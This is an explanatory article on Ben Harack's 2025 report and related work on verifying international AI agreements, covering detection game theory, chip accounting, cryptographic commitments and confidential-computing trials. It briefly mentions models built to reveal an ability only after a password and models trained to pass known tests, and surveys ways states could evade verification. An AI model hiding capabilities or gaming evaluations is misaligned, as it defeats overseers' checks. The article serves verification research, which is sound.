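# Ben Harack on whether, and how soon, international AI agreements could be verified

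## Who is Ben Harack, and what does he say about verifying AI agreements?

Ben Harack is a doctoral student in international relations at the University of Oxford and lead author of a 2025 report on whether countries could verify each other's compliance with agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). A government that accepts limits on how it builds or uses AI will want to know whether its rivals keep to the same limits. Harack thinks governments could verify this for many agreements, though in some cases only after years of engineering and diplomacy.

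The Oxford Martin School's profile, *Ben Harack*, lists his degrees in computer science, mathematics, physics and psychology, and a master's thesis on the physics of semiconductors, the materials used in computer chips. He then spent a decade in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and engineering manager. He moved to international relations because he worried that AI will probably become extraordinarily hard to control as it grows more powerful, and that an unchecked race for such technologies could upend the global order and perhaps set off a nuclear war. At Oxford, he studies whether AI could trigger a world war and how to prevent one. His page at the Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR), *Benjamin Harack*, lists verification as a particular focus.

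In *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Harack (2026) writes that verifying AI is "possible, but it is not trivial". When the report came out, Harack (2025) wrote on social media that the task was "neither impossible nor trivial". The article opens by contrasting a child, whose parent can usually see whether it has brushed its teeth, with a nuclear-armed state, which can hide what it does and has reasons to. Harack places AI near the nuclear end of that range.

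The slogan rests on the three main findings of *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). First, many international AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, and rules for computing in data centers could become verifiable within a few years if states made a serious effort. Second, detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive uses, above all weapons, face technical and political barriers that make agreement unlikely. Third, near-term research and policy can improve the odds of verifiable agreements by making verification cheaper and less threatening to the security of the states that submit to it.

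### What he has signed, and with whom

The report has 27 authors. According to its title page, each contributed ideas or writing, but authorship "does not imply agreement with every claim made in the report". The names are listed in approximate order of contribution. Harack's is first and he is the corresponding author, so he presumably stands behind the main argument, but no single sentence can safely be attributed to him.

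In the Lawfare article, published under his name alone, Harack repeats that verification is possible, that existing technology is enough to begin with, and that a fuller system needs a few years of work. He does not discuss AI-enabled weapons in the article, so the pessimistic finding about them comes only from the joint report.

There is little else on record from Harack about verification. The Oxford University International Relations Society announced a public talk by him, *International AI Verification and its Consequences for War, Peace, and Prosperity*, for 15 October 2025. The announcement describes the topic in two sentences, and no recording seems to be public. BISA (2026), the British International Studies Association, scheduled a conference paper by Harack alone, "Prospects for International AI Verification and Arms Control", for 5 June 2026. An abstract that BISA posted for the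 same hour names no author but closely fits that title. It frames the whole problem as "verifying that computations follow computational rules", which its author expects will make the problem easier to analyse and solve. The page has no paper attached.

Harack has also contributed to several works that others led. One is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025), on which he is fifth of eleven authors. The paper weighs four areas of technical work against the risks of cooperating with a rival, and concludes that rivals may be well placed to develop verification methods together. This matters for his case because several of the schemes in the 2025 report need the two sides to build equipment jointly.

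Harack's interview with his department, DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, contains no argument about whether anyone could verify an agreement. In it, he discusses a 2025 memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Charles Martinet led the memo, and Harack says he was one of the main people who contributed direct support and writing. The memo proposes that middle powers such as the United Kingdom, which cannot match the United States or China in building the most capable AI systems, build such systems together. Otherwise, each must choose between depending on a foreign system and letting its economy and military fall behind. Harack adds that more than 80% of top AI researchers come from these countries, and that a third force of this kind could make war between two AI blocs less likely, a concern he also raises in his other work.

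### Provers, Verifiers and the things they would check

Harack and colleagues define verification broadly, as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. This includes much of what other writers call reporting or monitoring. They call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the other state or international institution that checks it the Verifier. When two rivals accept the same limits, each has to fill both roles.

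The report assumes that a Prover will follow the rules only to the extent that it expects to be caught breaking them, so a verification scheme has to work without good faith. Cryptographers call this type of opponent a covert adversary.

States can check some things without the other side's help, for example by photographing a construction site from a satellite or having intelligence services steal documents. The report calls this unilateral verification, and it has sometimes been enough. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century did without inspections because no state could hide a fleet under construction. In cooperative verification, the Prover takes part, for example by admitting inspectors or letting agreed equipment record what its machines do. AI needs cooperative verification for most purposes, because a rival can estimate a data center's size and power use from outside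 but cannot reliably learn what its computers are calculating.

Their calculations fall into a few phases. In training, a computer creates an AI model by working through large amounts of data and adjusting the model until it performs well. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behavior in more detail. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or steer a machine. An agreement could set rules for any of these phases, such as which data may go into training, which safety tests a model must pass, or who may run it. Newer "reasoning" models do much more of their computing during inference, so rules that covered only training would miss a growing share of what makes a system capable.

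All of these phases need data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialized chips that run the calculations). The report's schemes rely mainly on compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and monitor, while anyone can copy data or code without leaving a trace. When the report appeared, training one of the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

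### Why a deal can depend on detection

Harack and colleagues explain the value of verification through the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Two players would do better if both cooperated than if both cheated, yet each gains by cheating whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat if they play only once, but cooperation can last if they expect to meet again, and only if each can detect cheating and will punish it.

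A simple example shows how much those two conditions matter. Suppose two states agree to limit some kind of AI. In a year when both keep the deal, each gains 3 points. When both break it, each gains 1. A state that cheats while the other complies gains 5, and the other gets nothing. After every year there is a 90% chance that the rivalry continues, so it lasts ten years on average. Suppose also that the honest state cannot detect cheating from its own score, because the damage would show only in some later crisis. It has to rely on verification, and if it catches the other state cheating, it leaves the deal for good, after which each side gains 1 point a year.

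| What happens | Expected total for the state in question |
|---|---|
| Both states keep the deal | 30 |
| It cheats every year and the other never notices | 50 |
| It cheats, and the other notices but does nothing | 50 |
| It cheats, and the other notices after one year and leaves | 14 |
| It cheats, with a 10% chance of detection each year | 31.1 |
| It cheats, with a 20% chance of detection each year | 24.3 |

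Without detection, a state gets 50 from cheating and 30 from honesty. Both states know this, so neither has reason to sign. Detection makes no difference unless cheating is also punished. A state that is caught and punished ends up with 14, less than half of what it would have got by being honest.

The last two rows show that detection need not be certain. Write *p* for the yearly chance of detection, *T* for what a year of successful cheating brings, and *V* for the cheater's expected total. The cheater collects *T* now. With 90% probability there is a next year, in which the cheater either has been found out and can expect 10 more points, or has escaped and stands where it stood before:

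*V* = *T* + 0.9 × [10*p* + (1 − *p*)*V*]

Cheating brings no gain when *V* is no more than 30, and solving for *p* gives *p* ≥ (*T* − 3)/18. With *T* at 5, a yearly chance of detection of about 11% is enough. If detection is certain but slow, cheating still loses when the response comes after six years (28.7 points) but wins when it takes seven (30.9). Harack and colleagues likewise say that quick recognition of cheating can sustain cooperation even between fairly impatient players. They contrast open war, which is rare, with cyber attacks, which happen all the time. A state that invades another knows that its victim will recognise the attacker and hit back, whereas a victim of hacking often cannot tell who did it.

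The formula also shows that cheating becomes harder to deter as its value rises. If a year of secret cheating were worth 20 points, the Verifier would need a yearly detection rate above 94%. Above 21 points, even certain detection a year later would come too late to deter it. This is a concern for AI because some governments may come to believe that a short secret lead would bring a lasting military advantage. The report accepts that higher stakes demand more reliable verification, and compares this to nuclear inspections, where the time a state would need to build a bomb affects how often inspectors must visit.

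### What earlier treaties suggest

The report's main example of verification opening the way to a deal is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles. Toward the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles had widened the range of realistic arms-control deals, and the treaty followed. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, testified in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough. By the arithmetic above, imperfect verification can be enough as long as the gain from cheating stays moderate.

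States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. This precedent supports Harack's claim that technical work on verification can make a treaty possible, but it also suggests that states may wait a long time for one on AI.

States don't always require verification before joining an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, but states joined it, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They considered biological weapons less useful than chemical or nuclear ones, so cheating seemed to offer little gain. Few governments now see advanced AI that way, so Harack and colleagues expect any major AI agreement to need strong checks.

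The report acknowledges that these treaties achieved little. Cold War arms control only somewhat restrained the nuclear build-up, and when states gave up chemical and biological weapons, the nuclear powers still had a stronger weapon. The report also gives a pessimistic reading, in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. The precedents therefore support the claim that good verification makes some deals possible that would otherwise fail, but they do not show that governments will want such a deal for AI.

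### Prosperity, peace and safety

In the Lawfare article Harack gives three reasons to want verification anyway, starting with prosperity. People, companies and governments hesitate to buy products they cannot trust, and an AI company might sell more if independent scrutiny could show that it obeys the law, protects or deletes customer data and delivers the quality it promises. The report adds an international benefit, citing civil aviation and shipping as industries that grew worldwide because they had common rules. Ordinary domestic auditors could provide much of the benefit to companies without a treaty. Harack seems to count on this, since he expects commercial demand to help pay for tools that states could later use on each other.

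Peace is the reason closest to his own research. He writes that war stays avoidable as long as peace looks preferable, and that this judgment depends on credible information about the other side. The report describes two ways an AI race could end in war. Arming might become so expensive that a state prefers to fight now and spend less later. Or a state might see a rival about to gain a decisive advantage and attack first to prevent it. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, described the second danger in 1960. He argued that a country close to an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way to do so, before a desperate opponent strikes. The hard part is making the renunciation believable. Harack gives the examples of a state showing that its civilian computers are not doing military work, or that it is not building superintelligence,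 meaning AI far more capable than any human.

His third reason is safety. AI could do great harm if people misused it or lost control of it, and one disaster anywhere could damage the whole industry. He compares such a disaster to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which hurt the prospects of nuclear power far beyond the two plants. Companies therefore have an interest in common safety rules. But a company that bears the expense of following them is at a disadvantage to a competitor that only pretends to, and without verification it cannot tell which competitors are pretending.

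## Which AI agreements does he think states could verify?

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families, according to what a Verifier would have to check. States could transfer knowledge to one another, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources in a joint project, prepare for AI emergencies, or regulate AI under shared rules. The table gives their verdicts on an example from each family. Regulation has two rows because the verdicts on data centers and weapons differ so much.

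| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computations and respond to them | No | Maybe |
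| Regulate | Set rules for data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that the sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable. The verdicts are the authors' approximate judgments, given without probabilities.

### Sharing and pooling

When one state shares knowledge with another, both have something to check. The receiver wants to know that the information is genuine and complete. It can sometimes check that the information is genuine by repeating the work, but checking that it is complete is much harder, because the sender may have done research that no outsider knows about. States will sign such agreements, as they did with the World Health Organization's rules on reporting health emergencies, but they do not reliably report major emergencies under those rules.

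The sender wants to know that the receiver will not leak the knowledge or put it to military use. The receiver may also distrust the sender. The United States once shared with the Soviet Union a technology for keeping nuclear weapons under central control. When it considered sharing similar technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that the equipment might let Washington block Pakistan's weapons, and no method available at the time could settle whether it would.

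Chips raise the same problems. The receiver has to know that nobody has tampered with them, and the sender has to know that the receiver will not resell them or use them for a forbidden purpose. A sender can avoid some of these problems by keeping the chips at home and selling access over the internet, but then the receiver depends on a foreign government not to cut it off. Harack and colleagues expect better technology to help only a little with either kind of transfer, so the verdicts stay the same after five years.

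Pooling is easier to verify because the members set up a common institution, through which they can normally see whether anyone is misusing the contributions. Most precedents involved modest stakes, but the European Coal and Steel Community dealt with its members' core interests in security and prosperity. The report's "yes" does not cover every joint project. In one variant, states would develop the most dangerous kinds of AI only in a single shared project and ban them everywhere else. The members could monitor the project, but to check the ban they would need the same tools as for regulation, and the report's answer on those tools is "no" for today.

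### Emergencies and rules for data centers

An emergency agreement would need systems that detect a dangerous computation, alert governments and perhaps shut the computation down. Detection requires much the same access as regulation and could become possible along with it. Responding is harder. A state might use a shared off switch to cripple an enemy's AI during a war. The switch might also go unused in a real emergency if a few states could each veto its use, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action by the Council.

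States can't yet verify agreements to regulate data centers because they lack the equipment, which Harack and colleagues think they could build. At present, a state has no credible way to show a rival which rules its computations followed. With the right hardware, it could produce a trustworthy record of them and let software that both sides had agreed on test that record, without handing over the contents.

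States might cap the size of models, ban training data that would help someone build a biological weapon, or forbid training methods that produce systems able to plan far ahead. They might also require a model to pass certain tests. Harack and colleagues suggest three checks for such rules. The Verifier first examines the training plan, meaning the data, code and settings that the developer intends to use. It then asks for a "proof of training", which is evidence that this plan produced the finished model. Finally, it tests the model. Without the proof of training, a developer could submit a harmless plan and train something else. Tests alone would not be enough, because a developer can build a model that shows an ability only after it receives a password.

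The timing of these checks also matters. A check before training can stop a violation. A check afterwards can use more information, but the forbidden model may already exist by then. To enforce a size cap, states could arrange their chips so that very large models are slow and expensive to train. This would reveal almost nothing about what anyone was computing, but it would also hamper permitted work and probably fall short of a true ban. A more exact rule would leave other work unaffected, but the Verifier's software would have to examine more information.

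Rules on how people use a finished model are harder to check. Someone who wants to fix flaws in software and someone who wants to exploit them may send the model identical requests to find them. Even a little use could do great harm, so a Verifier would have to cover a large share of all use, and most existing methods of proving what a model did run many times slower than the model itself. Harack and colleagues therefore propose random checks. The data center first issues a cryptographic commitment for each exchange, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. The Verifier chooses which exchanges to examine only after that, so the Prover cannot prepare clean records for those exchanges in advance.

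The "yes" applies to hardware the agreement covers. Fine-tuning takes little computing power, so once copies of a model circulate widely, people can alter it on machines that no inspector monitors. The report calls fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully then.

### Why weapons are the exception

The conclusion about weapons applies to mobile devices that carry their own AI. An inspector who walks through a data center sees the building's layout, hardware and cables, which is roughly what the inspection is meant to check. But almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy develop countermeasures, and the owner can change the weapon's software after the inspectors leave.

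Harack and colleagues consider four ways around this, all of which have problems. A state could show that the AI in a weapon has no control over firing, but inspectors would have to study the design and repeat the check in some way for every weapon of that type. Even then, a computer elsewhere could send the command to fire. A state could instead show that the device has too little computing power, memory or electricity to act on its own. Both checks look technically possible, but they reveal the design to inspectors.

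The other two approaches deal with the software and its use. A state might prove that the model installed in the weapon is an approved one, but this would take special hardware that, as far as the authors know, nobody has built. Or it could log what the weapon does and submit the logs later, perhaps years after a war. Logging needs little new technology, and even a late check might deter some misuse. But human reviewers would learn about the state's operations and equipment, and replacing them with software would require turning the laws of war into rules that a computer can apply.

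This pessimism does not apply to military models run in data centers. They pose a different technical problem, which the report's schemes are meant to handle, though the authors expect civilian systems to be easier to verify.

### Four pessimistic assumptions

To avoid conclusions that hold only under favorable conditions, Harack and colleagues make four assumptions that count against them:

- Developers can split the training of a large model among distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking as well as large ones.
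- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute yields much more capable systems.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to govern even that secret work in detail.

The first assumption already has support. Google trained a version of its Gemini model across several data centers, and the authors cite calculations suggesting that efficient distributed training is hard to rule out. Distributed training also deprives the Verifier of a useful clue, because if large models could be trained only in one place, a state that paid for an enormous data center would reveal its plans.

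A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work if some of them turn out to be false. If distributed training proves inefficient, for example, the Verifier would have fewer sites to worry about, and the scheme would be more elaborate than necessary but still sound. The "yes" for data centers is therefore stronger than it would be if it depended on, say, armies staying out of the agreement.

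Some of the report's assumptions favor verification, such as that specialized AI chips will keep a large advantage over ordinary ones. If ordinary gaming hardware became good enough for dangerous work, the number of chips to watch would be "staggering", according to the report. Its positive verdicts also depend on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it.

### Why the checks center on chips

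A Verifier would struggle to monitor data or code, because both are easy to copy. Algorithms are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a state could control them only by controlling the people who know them. People are hard to monitor too, because a state can let inspectors interview its engineers but make sure that only loyal ones know about a violation. The state also can't easily show that no other team exists.

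Chips are easier to keep track of, partly because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of those chips. Harack and colleagues contrast this with cyber weapons, which someone could write on ordinary hardware costing a few hundred dollars. They estimated in 2025 that even a moderately significant AI system cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

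Harack and colleagues give a supporting role to unilateral verification, in which a state monitors the other side's chips from outside. They would use it mainly to test whether the other side's declarations are complete, because outside monitoring has several limits. Every agreement on nuclear weapons before the INF Treaty of 1987 relied on it, but a missile silo has one purpose, while the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a forbidden model, and satellite images cannot show which. Spies can sometimes find out, but a state cannot rely on its spies every year, and its rival may have worse ones. A government that does learn of a violation may also keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose the source.

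### Proving that there is no secret project

The hardest objection is that a state can open every data center it has declared and still have an undeclared one. A country can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none, or that it has no secret AI project.

Harack and colleagues have three replies. Verification can start from declarations, which replace a vague question about a whole country with specific claims about named sites. The Verifier can then look for omissions, using satellites, intelligence and inconsistencies in the other side's declarations. And because the supply of chips is finite, every chip a state accounts for is one fewer available for a hidden project.

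Declarations would be of little use if a state could hide a large project among ordinary work at the declared sites. Suppose a state splits a banned training run into 1,000 small jobs, and inspectors check each job with a probability of 1%. If they always recognize a violation when they check one, the chance that they catch at least one job is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. With a probability of 0.1% per job, it is still about 63%. Harack and colleagues therefore think that random checks of small jobs, combined with closer attention to large ones, would expose a major violation.

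The weak point is the assumption that inspectors would recognize a violation when they checked one. A small piece of a banned run may look like ordinary work, and according to the report, workloads are hard to classify from usage data even when nobody is hiding anything. If inspectors recognized only one violation in ten, the 1% check would do no better than a 0.1% check in which they recognized every one. To recognize violations reliably, they would need to see the code and data, or at least have software that could examine them.

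If a training run takes place entirely on chips that the inspectors don't know about, they have no chance of catching it at any sampling rate, and the Verifier has to fall back on counting chips. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware, and say that whether the other 20% matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. For a ban on the largest models, it would matter a lot. A state with a million advanced chips would have 200,000 unmonitored, while the largest training runs of 2025 used tens of thousands. Coverage of 99% would leave 10,000, which is probably too few for a run of that size, but better algorithms could lower the number needed.

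The count also has to start from the right total, because a state that makes chips in secret could account for every known chip and still have more. Harack and colleagues concede this but reply that the money and skilled workers a country puts into its known factories are not available for hidden ones. This allows only a rough estimate of what might be missing. They also suggest researching whether a state could show that its power grid supplies no hidden data centers without revealing the grid's layout, but nobody has yet worked out how to do that.

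Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of accounting. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, with possible equivalents for AI. Nuclear facilities must give the agency an itemized list of their material, which it checks against its inspectors' own measurements. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand such lists. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium, and that of a public database of news, patents, shipping records and similar material as high, since researchers could build the database without any government's permission.

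These ratings are awkward for Harack's case because it depends most on the tool that Krawec thinks is furthest off. But the low rating reflects a missing institution, and two rivals could agree to exchange lists directly. The report leaves open whether an international body is needed. Krawec's account of the IAEA also supports the search for omissions. The agency compares states' declarations with its inspectors' findings and with information from other sources, so a false declaration has to agree with all of this evidence to go undetected. The public database could supply some of that outside information for AI, but a well-hidden project would leave few traces in it.

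Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, accepts the objection in *Proving the Negative* (2026): "We will not prove the negative." He thinks states should instead aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. This would let both countries keep building AI without taking each other by surprise.

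Daley separates three problems that people often treat as one. The first is detecting a hidden cluster of chips. The second is adding up the pieces of a training run split among several companies or countries. The third is efficiency, because better algorithms could let a developer stay under the limit and still build what the limit was supposed to prevent. Counting chips helps with the first problem, within the limits described above, and random checks help with the second as long as the pieces run on declared chips. Neither helps with the third, so states would have to keep revising the limit. Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now but not permanently, partly because computing is shifting toward inference.

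He also doubts that technical work can settle how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither government got its number from seismologists, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Analysts can calculate that one sampling rate catches 63% of violations and another nearly all of them, but governments still have to decide which is acceptable, and opponents of a deal can always ask for more verification.

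Daley disagrees most sharply with Harack and colleagues about progress in monitoring. They expect better tools to make more agreements possible. Daley warns that better tools can also make agreement harder, because software that detects a banned training run may also reveal, from the same records, how fast a rival is advancing and where its bottlenecks are. The rival then releases less data, which increases doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Whether this happens depends on how much a check reveals beyond compliance.

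## Can a state prove that it complies without exposing its secrets?

Evidence that a state is keeping an agreement can also help its enemies. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed the UN inspectors checking Iraq's disarmament because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Outsiders could easily mistake this secrecy for an attempt to hide weapons.

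The tradeoff between proving compliance and protecting secrets is another main reason why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. Defensive and offensive research are so alike that inspectors would have had to study the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets. The locations of AI chips pose a similar problem. A Verifier would like to confirm that every chip is at its declared location, but an army that depends on its chips does not want a rival to know where to attack them.

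The tradeoff is more severe when the information is more sensitive, when a check reveals more beyond compliance, and when the rival knows less already. If the rival's spies have already seen everything an inspection would reveal, the inspection exposes no new secrets. A check that revealed only whether the Prover complied would also expose none, however sensitive the site. Nuclear inspectors have moved toward this kind of check by physical means, such as weighing or measuring a covered object instead of looking at it. Harack and colleagues want to do the same for computation, using cryptography instead of a physical cover to hide the details.

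### Fixing data without showing it

Their scheme starts from the cryptographic commitment, which in a simple form is

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

Here *m* is the data, *r* is a long random number, and *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string, often 256 bits long. The Prover sends *c* to the Verifier now and keeps *m* and *r*. When the Prover later reveals them, anyone can apply *H* to them and check whether the result is *c*.

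A commitment is *hiding* if the Verifier can learn nothing useful about *m* from *c*. The random number is included for this purpose. Without it, a Verifier who knew that *m* was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which one matched. A commitment is *binding* if the Prover cannot find other data that give the same *c*. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding two inputs that share an output takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years.

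Binding guarantees only that the data has not changed since the Prover committed to it. A Prover that could choose what to commit to would simply commit to a false record. The commitments therefore have to come from the hardware that handles the real computation, and the Verifier has to be able to trust that hardware. Harack and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. Inspectors from both sides check the hardware in the Prover's data center and in a second, neutral data center. Sensors then watch both sites for tampering.
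2. The Prover trains or runs its model at home. The hardware sends the Verifier commitments to the code, the data and the results, and the Prover keeps the originals.
3. Later, the Prover sends the originals in encrypted form to the neutral data center.
4. Computers there hash the originals and compare the results with the earlier commitments.
5. If they match, the computers run the agreed checks on the data.
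6. Both sides receive the results, and the neutral data center deletes the data.

The two sides would build and guard the neutral data center together, preferably in a third country, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the site. Having several centers in different countries would stop any one host from demanding favors by threatening to close its own.

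Harack and colleagues call the ideal behind this design verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can tell what the Prover computed, but the Prover can later prove it exactly and completely. No existing system achieves this.

### A ban on training data, from start to finish

Suppose two states ban training AI models on detailed instructions for making viruses more dangerous. Before one of them trains a new model, they agree on a program that flags forbidden documents. During training, the hardware commits to each batch of documents, the training code, and copies of the unfinished model saved along the way. The Verifier receives these commitments as a long list of strings, from which it can learn little more than how much material went in.

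After training, the Prover sends everything to the neutral data center. The computers there check that the files match the commitments, and then the agreed program reads the documents. The computers also repeat selected stretches of the training to confirm that training on these documents turns one saved copy of the model into the next. They don't repeat the whole run because that would take as much computing as the original.

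Even when a computation is repeated honestly, the result may differ slightly, because chips can get different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a meeting on AI verification, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that overcomes these differences when a finished model's outputs are recomputed. The differences are harder to overcome when the model's training is recomputed.

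A Prover that wanted to break the ban could try several things:

| What the Prover does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Submits harmless documents in place of those it used | The hashes do not match the commitments |
| Leaves the forbidden documents out | Some commitments have no data to go with them |
| Disguises the forbidden documents before training | The program may miss them |
| Trains on chips it never declared | There are no commitments, and the Verifier has to fall back on counting chips |

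The cryptography deals with only the first two attempts. Harack and colleagues also warn that a model might derive dangerous methods from ordinary published science, so they would test what the finished model can do as well as what went into it.

A check after training cannot stop the Prover from training a forbidden model, but it can still stop the Prover from using one. The hardware could encrypt the finished model with keys from both sides, and the Verifier would release its key only after the model had passed. This gives the Prover a strong reason to cooperate, but it also lets a hostile Verifier delay the use of an expensive model by claiming that the results are unclear.

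### Existing chips or new network equipment

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce trustworthy commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature that chip makers developed for commercial customers. The chip runs code in a protected area, often called an enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of exactly which code it is running. An outsider who trusts the key can check the statement from anywhere.

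Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer confidential computing, so states could start soon on part of the world's AI hardware. But they would have to trust the chip's maker, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Size is another problem. In 2025, Harack and colleagues noted that Nvidia advertised Blackwell as able to run confidential computing across large clusters at close to normal speed. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are still typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, which take up several terabytes of memory. A treaty would be most likely to cover these models.

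The alternative is to leave the AI chips unchanged and add new hardware to the network that connects them. This equipment would copy all traffic into a log for the Prover and send the Verifier a stream of commitments to that log. It could work with older chips and with chips that neither side trusts. Because it would do one narrow job, the two sides might be able to build it from simple components that both can inspect.

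Nobody has built such a system, and it may not be able to handle the traffic. Chips that work closely together are grouped into pods of dozens to hundreds, and they exchange enormous amounts of data. Harack and colleagues would therefore record mainly what enters and leaves each pod, but they do not yet know how large a pod could be before too much happened unseen inside it. If the two sides could not agree on one trustworthy device, each could install its own, and a mismatch between the two devices' commitments would raise an alarm.

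States could also use confidential computing and network equipment together. A Prover with a 20% chance of fooling one and a 5% chance of fooling the other would have a 1% chance of fooling both if the two failed independently. But their failures would not be fully independent, because both rely on the same inspections and the same neutral data center, which would itself run something like confidential computing.

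### Why the tests must stay secret too

The Verifier also has reason to keep its tests secret. Harack points out that a Prover who knows the test questions can "teach to the test" and produce a model that passes while defying the purpose of the rule. Some tests would be dangerous to reveal, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain that knowledge.

Two of Harack's co-authors on the report, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, make a related point with Michael Osborne about companies and their outside evaluators. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), they argue that good evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluators'.

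But a secret test can be used for spying. Harack and colleagues imagine a Verifier that tests whether a military model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern. The result would not show whether the Prover complies, but it might reveal a weakness in the Prover's army. The Prover can read the code that runs the test but cannot see the images it uses.

Public programs could check the secret tests and report whether they serve their declared purpose, though a skilled Verifier could design tests that get past a public program. Experts from neutral states could inspect the tests' contents. The Prover could also refuse a suspicious test, but the Verifier might take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Harack and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. It limits the claim that the scheme would reveal only compliance, because what the results reveal depends on the Verifier's questions.

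### Inspectable code or trusted people

Harack prefers code to human inspectors because people remember what they see, and no one can check an inspector's mind or erase those memories afterwards. A program can be written to keep and send nothing beyond the agreed result, and both sides can read all of its code before it runs.

Code is weaker where the rule calls for judgment. Both sides can confirm that a program works as written and still be wrong about whether it will detect a disguised violation. When automated checks give an unclear answer, the joint report therefore calls for a human assessor, who would examine selected data inside the neutral data center and send out a single yes or no. The report mentions signaling the answer with flags that observers could see from far outside the building. Afterwards, the assessor might have to stay out of government and AI companies for some years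 or, in the most sensitive cases, live in isolation. Harack and colleagues concede that isolation looks unworkable in most situations.

There is some precedent for trusting people with secret material. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei let governments see sensitive information, such as source code, in tightly controlled rooms. But visitors can remember what they read, and a state that opened a military AI model to a rival's experts would risk far more than a company that shows its source code.

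### What the trials have shown

Harack writes that privacy-preserving verification is already possible for AI. His example is a trial by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the trial as a small-scale pilot. The partners tested an open-source model, standing in for Anthropic's own, on biology data hosted by the institute. They ran the test with OpenMined's PySyft software in a secure enclave on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip.

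Harack says the trial showed how organizations could inspect each other's code and then run it on their private data, but neither side put a secret at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the data as part of a public collection. It says that the trial gave useful feedback on the security and other features still needed to protect real assets, but missed the central milestone of two organizations protecting their actual secrets. The trial therefore gives little support to Harack's claim in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today".

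Better evidence came four months after his article, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a version of its Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. This time, both the model and the questions were real secrets. Google DeepMind's partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the evaluation institute AVERI and the benchmarking group MLCommons. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

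These trials support Harack's view that companies and regulators can begin with existing technology. In each trial, the owner handed over one model for testing, but under a treaty, a Verifier would also need to know how the owner had trained the model and what else was running in the data center.

### Secrets that a great power wants

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity. But if the United States or China tried hard to break it, he writes, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them".

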